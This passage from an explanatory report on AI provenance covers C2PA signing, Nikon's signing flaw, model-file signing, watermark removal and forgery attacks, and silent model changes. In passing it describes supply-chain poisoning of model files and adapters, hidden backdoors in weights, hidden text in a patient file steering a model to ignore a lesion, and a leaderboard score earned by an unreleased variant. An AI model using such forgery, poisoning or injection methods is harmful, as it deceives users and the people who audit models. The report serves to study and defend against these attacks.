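4. It includes a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms who holds the signing key.
5. It can also send a hash to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed record of the time.

The recipient's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and then checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Without that list, a forger could make a certificate in the vendor's name, and the signature would pass the mathematical check. C2PA (2025) compares this arrangement to the lists web browsers use to decide which websites' certificates to accept.

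Before a manufacturer can get a certificate, C2PA requires its product to pass a conformance and security evaluation, and the issuing authority may also demand evidence from the product's hardware. Earlier tools relied on an interim trust list with a less formal process. C2PA closed that list to new certificates on 1 January 2026, but files signed while an old certificate was valid still count as valid under the earlier rules. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that time-stamps let a checker confirm that a file was signed while its certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired.

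Suppose the clinic's vendor attaches a manifest to each report. If a reseller changes a word or moves the manifest to another report, the manifest's hash will no longer match the report. A successful check therefore shows that someone holding the vendor's certified key signed the manifest's statements about this exact file. As with the signed answers described earlier, the statements may still be false.

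The reseller can also remove the manifest. A screenshot doesn't include it, and some websites discard it from uploaded files. The picture or text looks the same, but the reader can no longer check where it came from. *Authenticity Debt* rightly treats unsigned content as unverified rather than false. As long as most legitimate files have no manifest, a missing one gives little reason for suspicion. Because manifests can be lost, some providers also put a hidden signal in the content itself, which can survive when the metadata does not.

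### Nikon's camera certificates

An honest signer can still sign something false. In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. A photographer, Adam Horshack, soon found that a flaw in one of the camera's shooting modes let him obtain a signature for a picture from a camera with no signing function.

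Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after releasing the software, and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) quotes the notice. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, and an online checking tool accepted it. The camera had applied its own real signature to an image it never captured, so he didn't need to steal a key or break the cryptography.

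Nikon then told its customers by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the full email. Photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost the proof for their real pictures, but Nikon had little choice, because signatures on real and false pictures looked the same. Time-stamps wouldn't have separated them either, since the flaw had been there from the first day.

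Invalidating the certificates also didn't take effect everywhere. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's service. The available checking tools could look up whether a certificate was still valid, but didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned this check on, his false images failed. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to make it the default. Until they do, a newspaper using such a tool with its default settings might still accept the pug image.

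Nikon's service was still off in late August 2026 (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced*, 2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can also confirm that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen, which makes it harder to pass off a photo of a fake image as real. This might not help against a flaw like Nikon's, because Horshack's pug image didn't come through the lens.

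An AI vendor could make a similar mistake. If its signing software accepts any text that arrives from the rest of its system, an intruder who can insert a false report there can get it signed without having the key. The vendor might later have to withdraw its signatures from thousands of real reports.

### Signing a model's files

A clinic that runs a model on its own computers needs to know whether it has the right files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains how developers can sign model files with Sigstore, a set of tools for signing software. The developer logs in, which ties the signature to an identity. The tools hash the model, sign a record containing the hash, and enter the signature in a public log. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

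She should also check whose signature it is and which model it covers. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, warn that a site that distributes models could pair a model with another model's signature. The hash check should catch this. But the site could also deliver the wrong model with that model's own valid signature. Only the name and perhaps the signer would then be wrong, so software that only reports "valid signature" would miss the swap.

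Checking a model file only at download doesn't detect later changes. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and argue for checking a model every time it loads. Ordinary methods are slow, taking up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which is small by current standards at about 1.6 billion weights. Their system hashes the model on the graphics processor, where it has to be loaded anyway, and was up to 269 times faster.

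A model usually includes files besides its weights. In C2PA's guidance, an example model that outlines brain tumours has one file for its structure and another for its weights, each with its own recorded hash. Language models often come with more files, including settings, a template that arranges the user's message, and code that formats the answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes attacks that altered what users saw from fifteen language and vision-language models by changing only such surrounding files, so a signature on the weights would have remained valid.

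Adapters create a similar gap. An adapter is a small add-on that changes how a large model behaves, and developers can distribute it separately. Someone who checks only the large model could therefore be running its original weights and still get a retrained model's answers. The safest approach is to sign a complete list of files and their hashes, and to refuse any file that isn't on it. The clinic can then compare this list with the material components it recorded at approval.

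C2PA's guidance also treats earlier models as ingredients of new ones, so the record of a retrained model names both the original model and the data used to retrain it. Spoczynski and colleagues regard model signing as a building block that must be combined with other tools to track a model's full history. The developer still has to report that history honestly.

### Old files with valid records

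Even a complete, correctly signed set of files can be the wrong one if it is out of date. *Modelstamp* tested this directly. Four of its eight test cases concerned the shared-key method described earlier:

| File delivered to the user | Result |
|---|---|
| New file with an unsigned record | Rejected |
| New file with a record made with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| New file with a record made by someone who has the shared key | Accepted |
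| Older file with its original record | Accepted |

The last result was expected, and public-key signatures have the same weakness. Suppose the clinic's vendor discovers that version 3 misses lesions near the edge of an image and releases version 3.1 to fix it. An attacker who controls the download could replay the version 3 file, and every hash and signature would still be correct. The clinic would then be running a model with a known fault that the attacker could exploit.

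To refuse the old file, the clinic's software needs a way to check which version is current. *Modelstamp* lists several, including a trusted record of the version, a counter that can only increase, time-stamps from a trusted authority, and a public log. All of them depend on information from outside the file. A newly installed computer, for example, has no record of version 3.1, so it would have to get the current version number from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

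The nonce that prevents replay of single answers doesn't help much here, because the developer signs a model once for many people to download and the signature can't include a fresh number from each of them. The developer could instead sign a short daily statement naming the current version, and the clinic's software could refuse to load a model without a recent statement.

Alternatively, the clinic could accept only the exact files it approved. That would block version 3.1 as well as version 2, which is reasonable if the clinic wants to test every change before using it. But it would keep version 3 in use after the vendor had found the fault. The clinic needs a way to learn which versions have been withdrawn, just as users of Nikon's signatures needed software that checked for withdrawn certificates.

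### What a publisher's name says about a model's ancestry

A model can be released under its publisher's real name and still mislead people about its origin. Developers often start from another company's weights, train them further, and release the result under a new name. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Most of these omissions may be innocent, but they make it easy to hide a model's source.

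In *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026), Cisco and its research partner VAIL examined whether a publisher's name and country predict a model's technical ancestry. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA documents whether it built each model on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or its own models. Cisco compared the models' weights, and VAIL compared their behaviour. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. If ancestry had no effect on similarity, Qwen's share of those models should be about the same as its share of the catalogue.

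For Nemotron models built on Qwen, Qwen's share of the closest neighbours was clearly higher than its share of the catalogue. Qwen made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue of 184 models but 20.9% of the closest neighbours, or 1.74 times the expected share. In VAIL's catalogue of 1,159 models, the shares were 14.9% and 28.1%, or 1.89 times. Both methods also put the three Nemotron groups in the same order, with the Qwen-based models closest to Qwen and the Llama-based ones furthest away. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, didn't show the same consistent pattern.

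Even without the fingerprints, NVIDIA's own documentation shows that a publisher's name doesn't reliably predict ancestry, since it lists three different origins under one family name. The fingerprints also show that traces of the original can remain detectable after further training and a new name. The fingerprints are much less useful for identifying the parent of a single model. Even for the Qwen-based models, between 72% and 79% of the closest neighbours came from other families. Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same data or the same teacher model. Cisco accepts that a match is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove descent, and *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error such a tool can make.

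A model's ancestry matters most when someone finds a fault. If a version of Qwen turned out to contain a hidden backdoor, a hospital that lists its models only by publisher might overlook a Nemotron model built on the same weights. The publisher's name is more useful for other questions, such as who is responsible for the model and who can change it.

### Legal duties to mark AI output

By December 2026, both the European Union and California required some AI providers to mark what their systems produce. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to include machine-readable marks showing that the output is artificially generated or manipulated. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing or don't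 substantially alter what the user supplied.

The same article separately requires organisations that use AI systems to disclose deepfakes, and to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty to disclose text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The EU mark has to indicate that AI made or altered the content, but it doesn't have to name the model. If a reseller gave a European clinic a shadow model's report, the report could carry an accurate mark and the clinic would still not know that the wrong model had written it.

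California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day in August, requires more information but covers fewer kinds of content. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. The provider must include a hidden disclosure with its name, the system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible and reasonable. It must also offer a free tool that detects these disclosures, and give users the option of a visible label.

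These items match several fields of a provenance claim, but not the input field. The law requires a version number, not a hash of the weights, so it has the same weakness as the model name in Flores's proposed signature.

California has also legislated against the loss of metadata. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and let users see it. They must not knowingly strip it from uploaded files. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold in the state will have to offer a hidden disclosure, so more manufacturers will need a way to revoke false signatures so that checking tools reject them.

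## Forged watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that software adds to an output while generating it. Unlike a C2PA manifest, it can survive copying and screenshots. Google has watermarked text in its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would do the same for Claude (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). People may come to treat watermarks as proof of origin, which gives forgers a reason to copy them.

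### How a text watermark works

The simplest kind is a method from 2023 known as KGW. It has three steps:

1. At each position in the text, a secret key and the preceding word determine which share γ of the vocabulary is favoured. The choice looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The software slightly raises the probability of the favoured words, so the model picks them more often.
3. A detector with the same key works out which words were favoured at each position and counts how many of them the text contains.

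In an unmarked text of *T* words, about γ*T* will be favoured by chance. The detector measures how far the actual count *g* is above this number, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose the imaginary vendor marks its reports this way, with γ = 0.25. An unmarked report of 200 words would have about 50 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A report with 90 has z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one unmarked text in a billion would score that high by chance.

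Short texts are harder to judge. A 50-word report with the same share of favoured words has a z of only 3.3, which is below a threshold of 4. Predictable text is also harder to judge, because the model has few words to choose from.

Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, a model normally chooses between them at random. The watermark uses a key and the preceding words to make that choice, without making any word more likely overall. The detector checks whether the text matches the choices the key would have produced.

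Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. It detected 39% of 200-token passages of watermarked prose and 56 to 59% of 400-token passages. On code, it did little better than chance. Google and Anthropic may use stronger settings, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

### Five changed words

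Suppose the vendor's 200-word report says there is no suspicious lesion and the patient does not need a biopsy. Someone reverses its meaning by changing "no" to "a" and "not" to "now", and alters three more words to keep the rest consistent. If all five original words were favoured and none of the new ones are, the count falls from 90 to 85 and z is still about 5.7.

Changing a word can also affect whether the next one counts as favoured, because the set of favoured words depends partly on the preceding word. Even if the edit lowers the count of favoured words by ten, z is 4.9. The detector would still find the vendor's mark in the edited report, although the vendor's model never wrote that version. Researchers call this piggybacking, because the false statement benefits from the real mark in the surrounding text.

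A watermark has to survive some editing to be useful, because people correct spelling and cut sentences. But the detector only counts words, so the watermark survives a harmful edit, such as a changed "no", as easily as a harmless one. A digital signature would expose the harmful edit, but it would also fail if somebody fixed a typo.

Researchers have tried to get both properties by making the watermark depend on meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes one method that trains a model to react to changes in meaning and ignore harmless rewording. This improves the trade-off without removing it. Methods that analyse meaning can also be slow. In tests on a small language model, *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) found that one of them slowed generation by a factor of three, while SynthID slowed it by 24%. Anthropic says the effect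 on Claude's speed is negligible.

Another approach puts two marks in the text, one that survives editing and one that breaks easily. If only the first remains, somebody has probably edited the text. The marks don't show what changed, so the clinic still wouldn't know whether the edit corrected punctuation or reversed the diagnosis.

### Removing, forging and claiming a mark

Removing a watermark hides a model's involvement, so the contractor who wrote discharge letters with a banned model might do this to avoid discovery. Removal is often easy. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing erased the mark from every text in which the detector had found a KGW mark, and from 58 of 59 texts with a SynthID mark. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) found that current tools for removing image watermarks leave a separate detectable signal, so an investigator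 might still learn that someone had tampered with an image.

Forging a watermark puts a company's mark on content that its model didn't produce, which is a form of origin spoofing.

A person can also claim someone else's work without copying its watermark, in what is called an ambiguity attack. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) discusses these attacks. For example, a thief can add his own watermark to an image that an artist has already watermarked. Both watermarks are then detectable, and neither shows who made the image.

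The problem is worse if claimants can choose their keys after seeing the work. By chance, about one key in 16,000 would give an ordinary 200-word text a z-score above 4, so a dishonest claimant could search for a key that seems to prove his case. A court should therefore accept only a key that the claimant committed to before the dispute.

Lee and colleagues propose a different remedy for AI images. An image generator starts from random noise determined by a seed. The artist uses a public function to compute her seed from her identity, the prompt, the model version and other settings. In a dispute, an adjudicator regenerates the image from these details and compares it with the disputed one. To claim the image, a thief would need details that include his own identity and happen to produce almost the same image. In tests with two versions of Stable Diffusion, the estimated chance of success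 was as low as 2⁻⁵⁰ per attempt, or about one in 10¹⁵, even after common alterations such as JPEG compression.

This method has no secret to leak, but the artist has to use it from the start and save the details. The adjudicator also has to be able to run the model, so the method wouldn't work for a closed model without the company's help.

### How often forged text passes

By 2024, researchers had shown that an attacker could use a collection of marked texts to learn the hidden rules a watermark uses to favor some words over others, an attack they called watermark stealing. Newer attacks succeed more often or need less data.

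In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *MarkSec* (2026), detectors accepted 98 to 100% of the texts from the most successful forgery method. The rate fell to between 47 and 64% when the text also had to pass an automatic quality check. The method requires access to the probabilities that the watermarked model assigns to words, which not every provider reveals. The forgery tests covered only KGW watermarks.

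Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) needed less access for *RLSpoofer*. They trained a small model on 100 pairs of texts, each with an unmarked original and a marked paraphrase, while the earlier attacks used 7,000 to 10,000 pairs. Training took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors and required neither the key nor a detector. The table shows how often their 4-billion-weight model rewrote a text so that it passed as marked and kept roughly the same meaning.

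| Watermark | How it marks text | RLSpoofer | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Raises favoured words | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| EWD | Raises favoured words | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| Unigram | Raises favoured words | 54.8% | 28.0% |
| SWEET | Raises favoured words | 52.3% | 43.3% |
| PF | Changes the random choice | 62.0% | 6.0% |
| PMark | Changes the random choice | 36.3% | 21.5% |

The PF result is the most worrying because SynthID-Text also works by changing the random choice, though Huang and colleagues didn't test SynthID-Text. The PF result is also the least stable. When they repeated the attack with 200 pairs, the success rate fell to 25.3%.

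How easily a watermark can be forged depends heavily on its design. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, report in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that attacks based on collected texts forged most of their samples when the watermark depended on the two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when it depended on three. With the longer context, however, each edit disrupts more of the signal. *StealthInk* (2025) also resisted an older stealing attack fairly well. After the attacker had collected answers to 30,000 prompts, the detector accepted 29% of the forgeries on one dataset, at a threshold that would wrongly accept up to 10% of unmarked text.

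### Images and detectors in public use

Forging image watermarks can take even less data. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one marked image. In *PGID* (2026), several watermarking schemes accepted nearly 100% of forged images. The same paper introduces a checking method that weakens the forged marks until they fall below the detection threshold. This method takes more computation than counting words because the checker has to run an image model.

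SynthID is probably the most widely used image watermark. Google had put it on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, a developer said he could remove SynthID marks from images and insert them into other works, but Google denied it, as Weatherbed reported in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*. Without a published success rate, it is hard to say how serious the threat is.

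Detectors can also give false results when no one has forged a watermark. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot Gemini to check a doctored White House photo for SynthID. Gemini first identified the photo as manipulated with Google's AI, but in a second test labelled it authentic. Google released its image and video detector worldwide on 7 October (Romero, 2026). Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the detector had labelled five apparently real images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

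### Catching forgeries with a second key

Publishing a detector lets anyone check a text, but it may also help forgers. Milis and colleagues found that up to 79% of forgeries succeeded when the detector revealed a score for every token, compared with at most about 1% when it only answered yes or no. Providers can therefore avoid most of this risk by returning only a verdict and limiting the number of queries.

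Milis and colleagues also propose using two keys, with one chosen at random for each token. The provider releases a detector for the public key and keeps the other key secret. In a genuine text, the two marks should be about equally strong. A forger who relies on the public detector strengthens only the public mark, so the provider can look for an imbalance.

Careful forgers can still succeed. In the hardest test, attackers could see token scores and edit up to 20% of the words while trying to keep the imbalance small. They fooled the public detector almost every time, and 45% of their forgeries also passed the private checks. Forgeries made by rephrasing the whole text passed at most 6% of the time.

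The public detector uses only half of the signal, so it needs longer texts to be as reliable as a detector that uses all of it. Only the provider can run the second check, so if a text embarrasses the provider, outsiders have to trust its claim that somebody forged the watermark.

### Watermarks that work like signatures

A provider could hide a digital signature in the text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which the model generates a block of text, and the software signs it and hides the signature in the word choices of the next block. In a public-key version of this idea, anyone can extract the signature and check it against the earlier block, but a forger can't sign a new block.

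The main drawback is that the text must be long. A common type of signature has 512 bits. If each word offers one bit of free choice, the signature alone takes 512 words, and more if it must survive editing, so the clinic's 200-word report would be too short. The scheme's published guarantee also applies to an idealised model that assigns every token equal probability, and real text offers much less choice. Milis and colleagues conclude that no current cryptographic watermark is robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

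An ordinary signature also fails if anyone edits the signed block. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) addresses this with signatures that stay valid for close copies. The scheme guarantees that a forger can't get the mark accepted without copying enough text from a real output. But the forger can put anything around the copied passage, and a copy with "no" changed to "a" could still count as close, so the watermark doesn't protect the clinic from the five changed words.

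### Proving that a mark is present

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a text has its watermark without revealing the key. The company publishes a commitment to its key in advance, then proves that the number of favoured words in the text is above the threshold. It can also prove that the mark is absent. In Nethermind's *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026), producing and checking the proofs took 305 to 455 milliseconds for texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens on a desktop processor. This takes far less computation than proving a model's whole calculation, because the proof only covers the count.

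Nethermind says that this prevents forgery because outsiders never see the secrets, but it prevents only attacks that need those secrets. Huang and colleagues' forgeries can contain enough favoured words to pass, so a proof that such a text has the mark would be valid. A company accused of producing a dangerous text could prove that the text lacks its mark, but this wouldn't clear the company, because someone may have removed the mark by paraphrasing a real answer.

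### A provider's log of its outputs

A provider can avoid some of these problems by keeping a log of everything its models write. When someone disputes a text's origin, the provider can search the log for a match. A forged text would have no match, however convincing its watermark. Each entry can also include the request, the time and the exact model version.

A provider can store its answers cheaply. If it generates a billion answers a day, 32-byte hashes of them take 32 gigabytes a day, but a hash only matches exact copies. Full texts of about 2,000 bytes each take 2 terabytes a day. With those, the provider could find the original of the altered report and see that it read "no suspicious lesion".

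The main drawback of logging full texts is the risk to privacy, because the log would contain medical reports and private conversations. Some customers' contracts may also forbid the provider to keep them. Searching for approximate matches takes more work than looking up a hash, and it can find the wrong text if many answers are similar.

Outsiders also have to trust the log. A provider could delete an embarrassing entry or refuse to search for it. If the provider published a digest of the whole log every day, outsiders could detect later changes, but they still couldn't tell whether it had recorded every answer. A match can also mislead, because a user can ask a model to repeat text the user wrote. The log should store the request too, which would show where the words came from.

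### What a detected watermark is worth as evidence

Even without forgery, the strength of the evidence depends on how common marked texts are. The detector that found 39% of marked 200-token passages also wrongly flagged 1% of others. If half of the texts an investigator examines came from the marked model, a flagged text has about a 97.5% chance of having come from it. If only one text in 100 did, the chance falls to about 28%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more marked texts.

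A strict threshold doesn't rule out forgery. A z-score of 6.5 makes chance an implausible explanation, but a skilled forger could produce the same score. A court would have to consider who had a motive to forge the mark and whether there is other evidence, such as a log entry.

A genuine watermark shows that the model probably contributed to the text at some point. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that someone may have changed the text or combined it with other material afterwards. The watermark doesn't show which request the model was answering or when, so an old report replayed for a new patient would still pass a watermark check.

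A watermark also rarely identifies the model version. Anthropic lists 19 Claude models whose text carries the watermark, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2, and describes detection only as a sign that Claude was involved. If a clinic approved Opus 5.5 and its vendor used Haiku 4.5 to save money, the reports would still have a genuine Claude watermark. Several companies can even use the same type of image watermark. OpenAI has used Google's SynthID in its images since May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

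The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, but other watermarks can encode a model version. Each extra bit uses some of the signal, so the text has to be longer. The provider could also retrain the model without changing the version number, as it could with a signed model name.

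## When the name stays and the model changes

A vendor that changes a model but keeps its name may not mean to deceive anyone. In most of the incidents that AI companies have explained, the weights hadn't changed, although users often suspected they had.

### Four things that people call drift

Suppose the clinic's radiologists complain in September that the tool misses more lesions than it did in June. There are four broad explanations:

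- The world changed. The clinic bought a new scanner, and its images look different from the ones the vendor used for training.
- The weights changed, because the vendor retrained the model.
- The settings or instructions changed. For example, the vendor reduced how much the model reasons before it answers, or told it to write shorter reports.
- The serving software developed a fault, such as an error in the code that prepares the images.

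Nagaraj explains that guidance on managing model risk treats drift as a loss of accuracy caused by a changing environment. The model still answers the same inputs in the same way, so this isn't behavioural drift.

The clinic can test whether the problem lies in its new scans or in the vendor's system by sending June's scans again. If the answers match June's, the new scanner is the likelier cause. If they don't, something probably changed at the vendor's end, but the answers alone won't show whether it was new weights, less reasoning or a blurred image, because any of these could cause the same missed lesion.

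The clinic's next step depends on the cause. The vendor can reverse a bad instruction in minutes, and fixing a fault should bring back the model the clinic tested. Retrained weights need new tests even if the complaints stop, because the model may have changed in ways nobody has complained about.

Several causes can also overlap. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a company whose AI search tool gets worse over the same two weeks that staff rebuild the document index, tighten a safety filter and edit the system prompt. The usual monitoring tracks speed and error rates, which both look normal. Unless the company recorded which components produced each answer, it may not notice the decline until complaints accumulate.

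### Names that move and names that stay

Customers choose a model by putting its name in each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider points at a new version from time to time. Others refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change. Customers can't always tell from the name which kind it is.

| Name in the request | What the provider promises |
|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
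| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed snapshot for the lifetime of the name |
| gemini-flash-latest | The newest Flash release, with two weeks' notice by email |
| gemini-3.5-flash | A stable model, which "usually" doesn't change |
| chat-latest | A recent ChatGPT model, which OpenAI updates regularly |

What a short Claude model name refers to depends on the model's generation. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, models before the 4.6 generation have full names that end in a date, and the shorter name is an alias. From 4.6 onwards, the short name refers to a snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that these newer names route to the latest version. Anthropic's older guide, *Models overview*, said that the company usually moved an alias within a week of a new release, and advised customers to use specific versions in finished products.

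Google warns that a "latest" name can point to a preview or experimental release as well as a stable one, but the aliases in Google Cloud's *Model versions* move only between stable models.

OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company introduced chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and had updated it three times by early October. OpenAI described it in June as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and from August as the latest model available to certain paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* explains that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists for this model is chat-latest itself. OpenAI recommends its other models for finished products, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to study the model that ChatGPT users actually get. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for dated snapshots of an earlier alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, so that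 published results would stay reproducible. Another user replied that the alias suited their work better than GPT-5 did, but that they couldn't lock in a version.

A model's answers can change even if its provider keeps the promise to hold a snapshot fixed. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a name, but reserves the right to change the software around the model, including the safety classifiers and the code that picks each word. It expects these changes to make only minor differences, which may be right on average, but a classifier that started blocking questions about breast scans would make a large difference to the clinic. The dated GPT-4o snapshot returned 37 different configuration codes, which suggests that OpenAI often changes its surrounding software.

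Providers also retire snapshots. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. A conversation that began with one model could therefore finish with another. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that customers can restore old versions of their own prompts and tests but not of the provider's model, because they usually can't keep a copy of the weights.

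### Who gains from a silent change

A provider can pass an audit and then make the service cheaper to run. Suppose the clinic's vendor charges per report, and its model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each report during the approval tests. If the vendor later halves the reasoning, its income stays the same while its computing costs fall by almost half. Unlike a provider that sends requests to a different model, this vendor still runs the approved weights, so a signature over a hash of the weights alone would still be valid. A provider could also loosen its safety filters after a safety audit, because refusals annoy customers.

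A firm can gain more by avoiding a new review than by saving on computing. Nagaraj describes a firm that must stop using a model until reviewers have approved each reported update. The firm wants the improvement without the delay, so it has a reason to hide the update. Suppose a review costs 500,000 dollars, including lost sales, and the penalty for hiding an update is 2 million. If the firm thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, hiding costs 400,000 on average and is cheaper than reporting. At 30%, the average rises to 600,000 and reporting is cheaper. Regulators can therefore improve compliance by catching more firms or by making small updates cheaper to review. Requiring a full review for every change makes hiding more attractive.

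An outsider can benefit from a model change they didn't cause. If the clinic had tested whether hidden text in a patient's file could make version 3 ignore a lesion, and version 3 had passed, a retrained version might still fail the same test. An attacker who keeps trying the trick would find out before the clinic, which has no reason to repeat a test the model passed.

Updates can affect safety even when they are meant to change something else. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve answer length, but OpenAI's automatic monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

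### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

A developer can also make the switch before release by having one variant ranked and releasing another. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from what Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version", not the variant that developers could download.

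LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised for human preference. LMArena changed its rules, then added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently, and the score was real. The case resembles replaying an output, because a genuine test record from one model appeared beside another model with nearly the same name. Checking the downloaded Maverick files wouldn't have revealed the mismatch, because they were exactly what Meta had published. A developer would have needed a hash of the model that the voters had judged.

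### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy seemed to collapse. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem …*, reported a fall from 98% to 2%.

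All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" without doing any arithmetic would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers that weren't prime. They report in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". They concluded that the model's default guess had changed and that neither version could really do the task.

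Chen and colleagues then revised the study to include 500 non-primes. On the balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the level of chance. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers non-prime, as the critics had found.

The March figure is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that every version was equally bad. If the March version still got about 98% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the non-primes right. This may be because the two teams tested different numbers. Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't rely on spotting small factors. The March version could probably do that, but there is little sign that it could test harder numbers for primality.

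Much of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. Chen and colleagues asked it to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just the answer. Without the instruction to think step by step, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, a much smaller gap. GPT-3.5 improved on the balanced test, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

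Something similar happened in the programming test. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it would run exactly as written, and the June version of GPT-4 had started to add text around its code. AI as Normal Technology objects that this penalised the model for trying to be helpful, without checking whether the code was right. The objection is sound if the question is whether GPT-4 had become a worse programmer. But the added text would have broken the product of a company whose software ran the answers automatically, even if the code was right, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves stress that such changes make it hard to build anything reliable on these models.

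Both snapshots in the study had dates, and customers could choose between them, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI secretly altered a version it had promised to keep. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the same fall in accuracy as a case in which customers had no version to go back to. Customers still had the older snapshot at the time of the study's tests, but they would have lost it later, since OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months.

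The study also does not support the rumour, popular at the time, that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse on purpose to save money. OpenAI denied this, and Zaharia confirmed that the study contained no such allegation. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the company accepted that performance on some tasks might have got worse. The programmer Simon Willison thought that most users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but he also complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without release notes (Willison, 2023).

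### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

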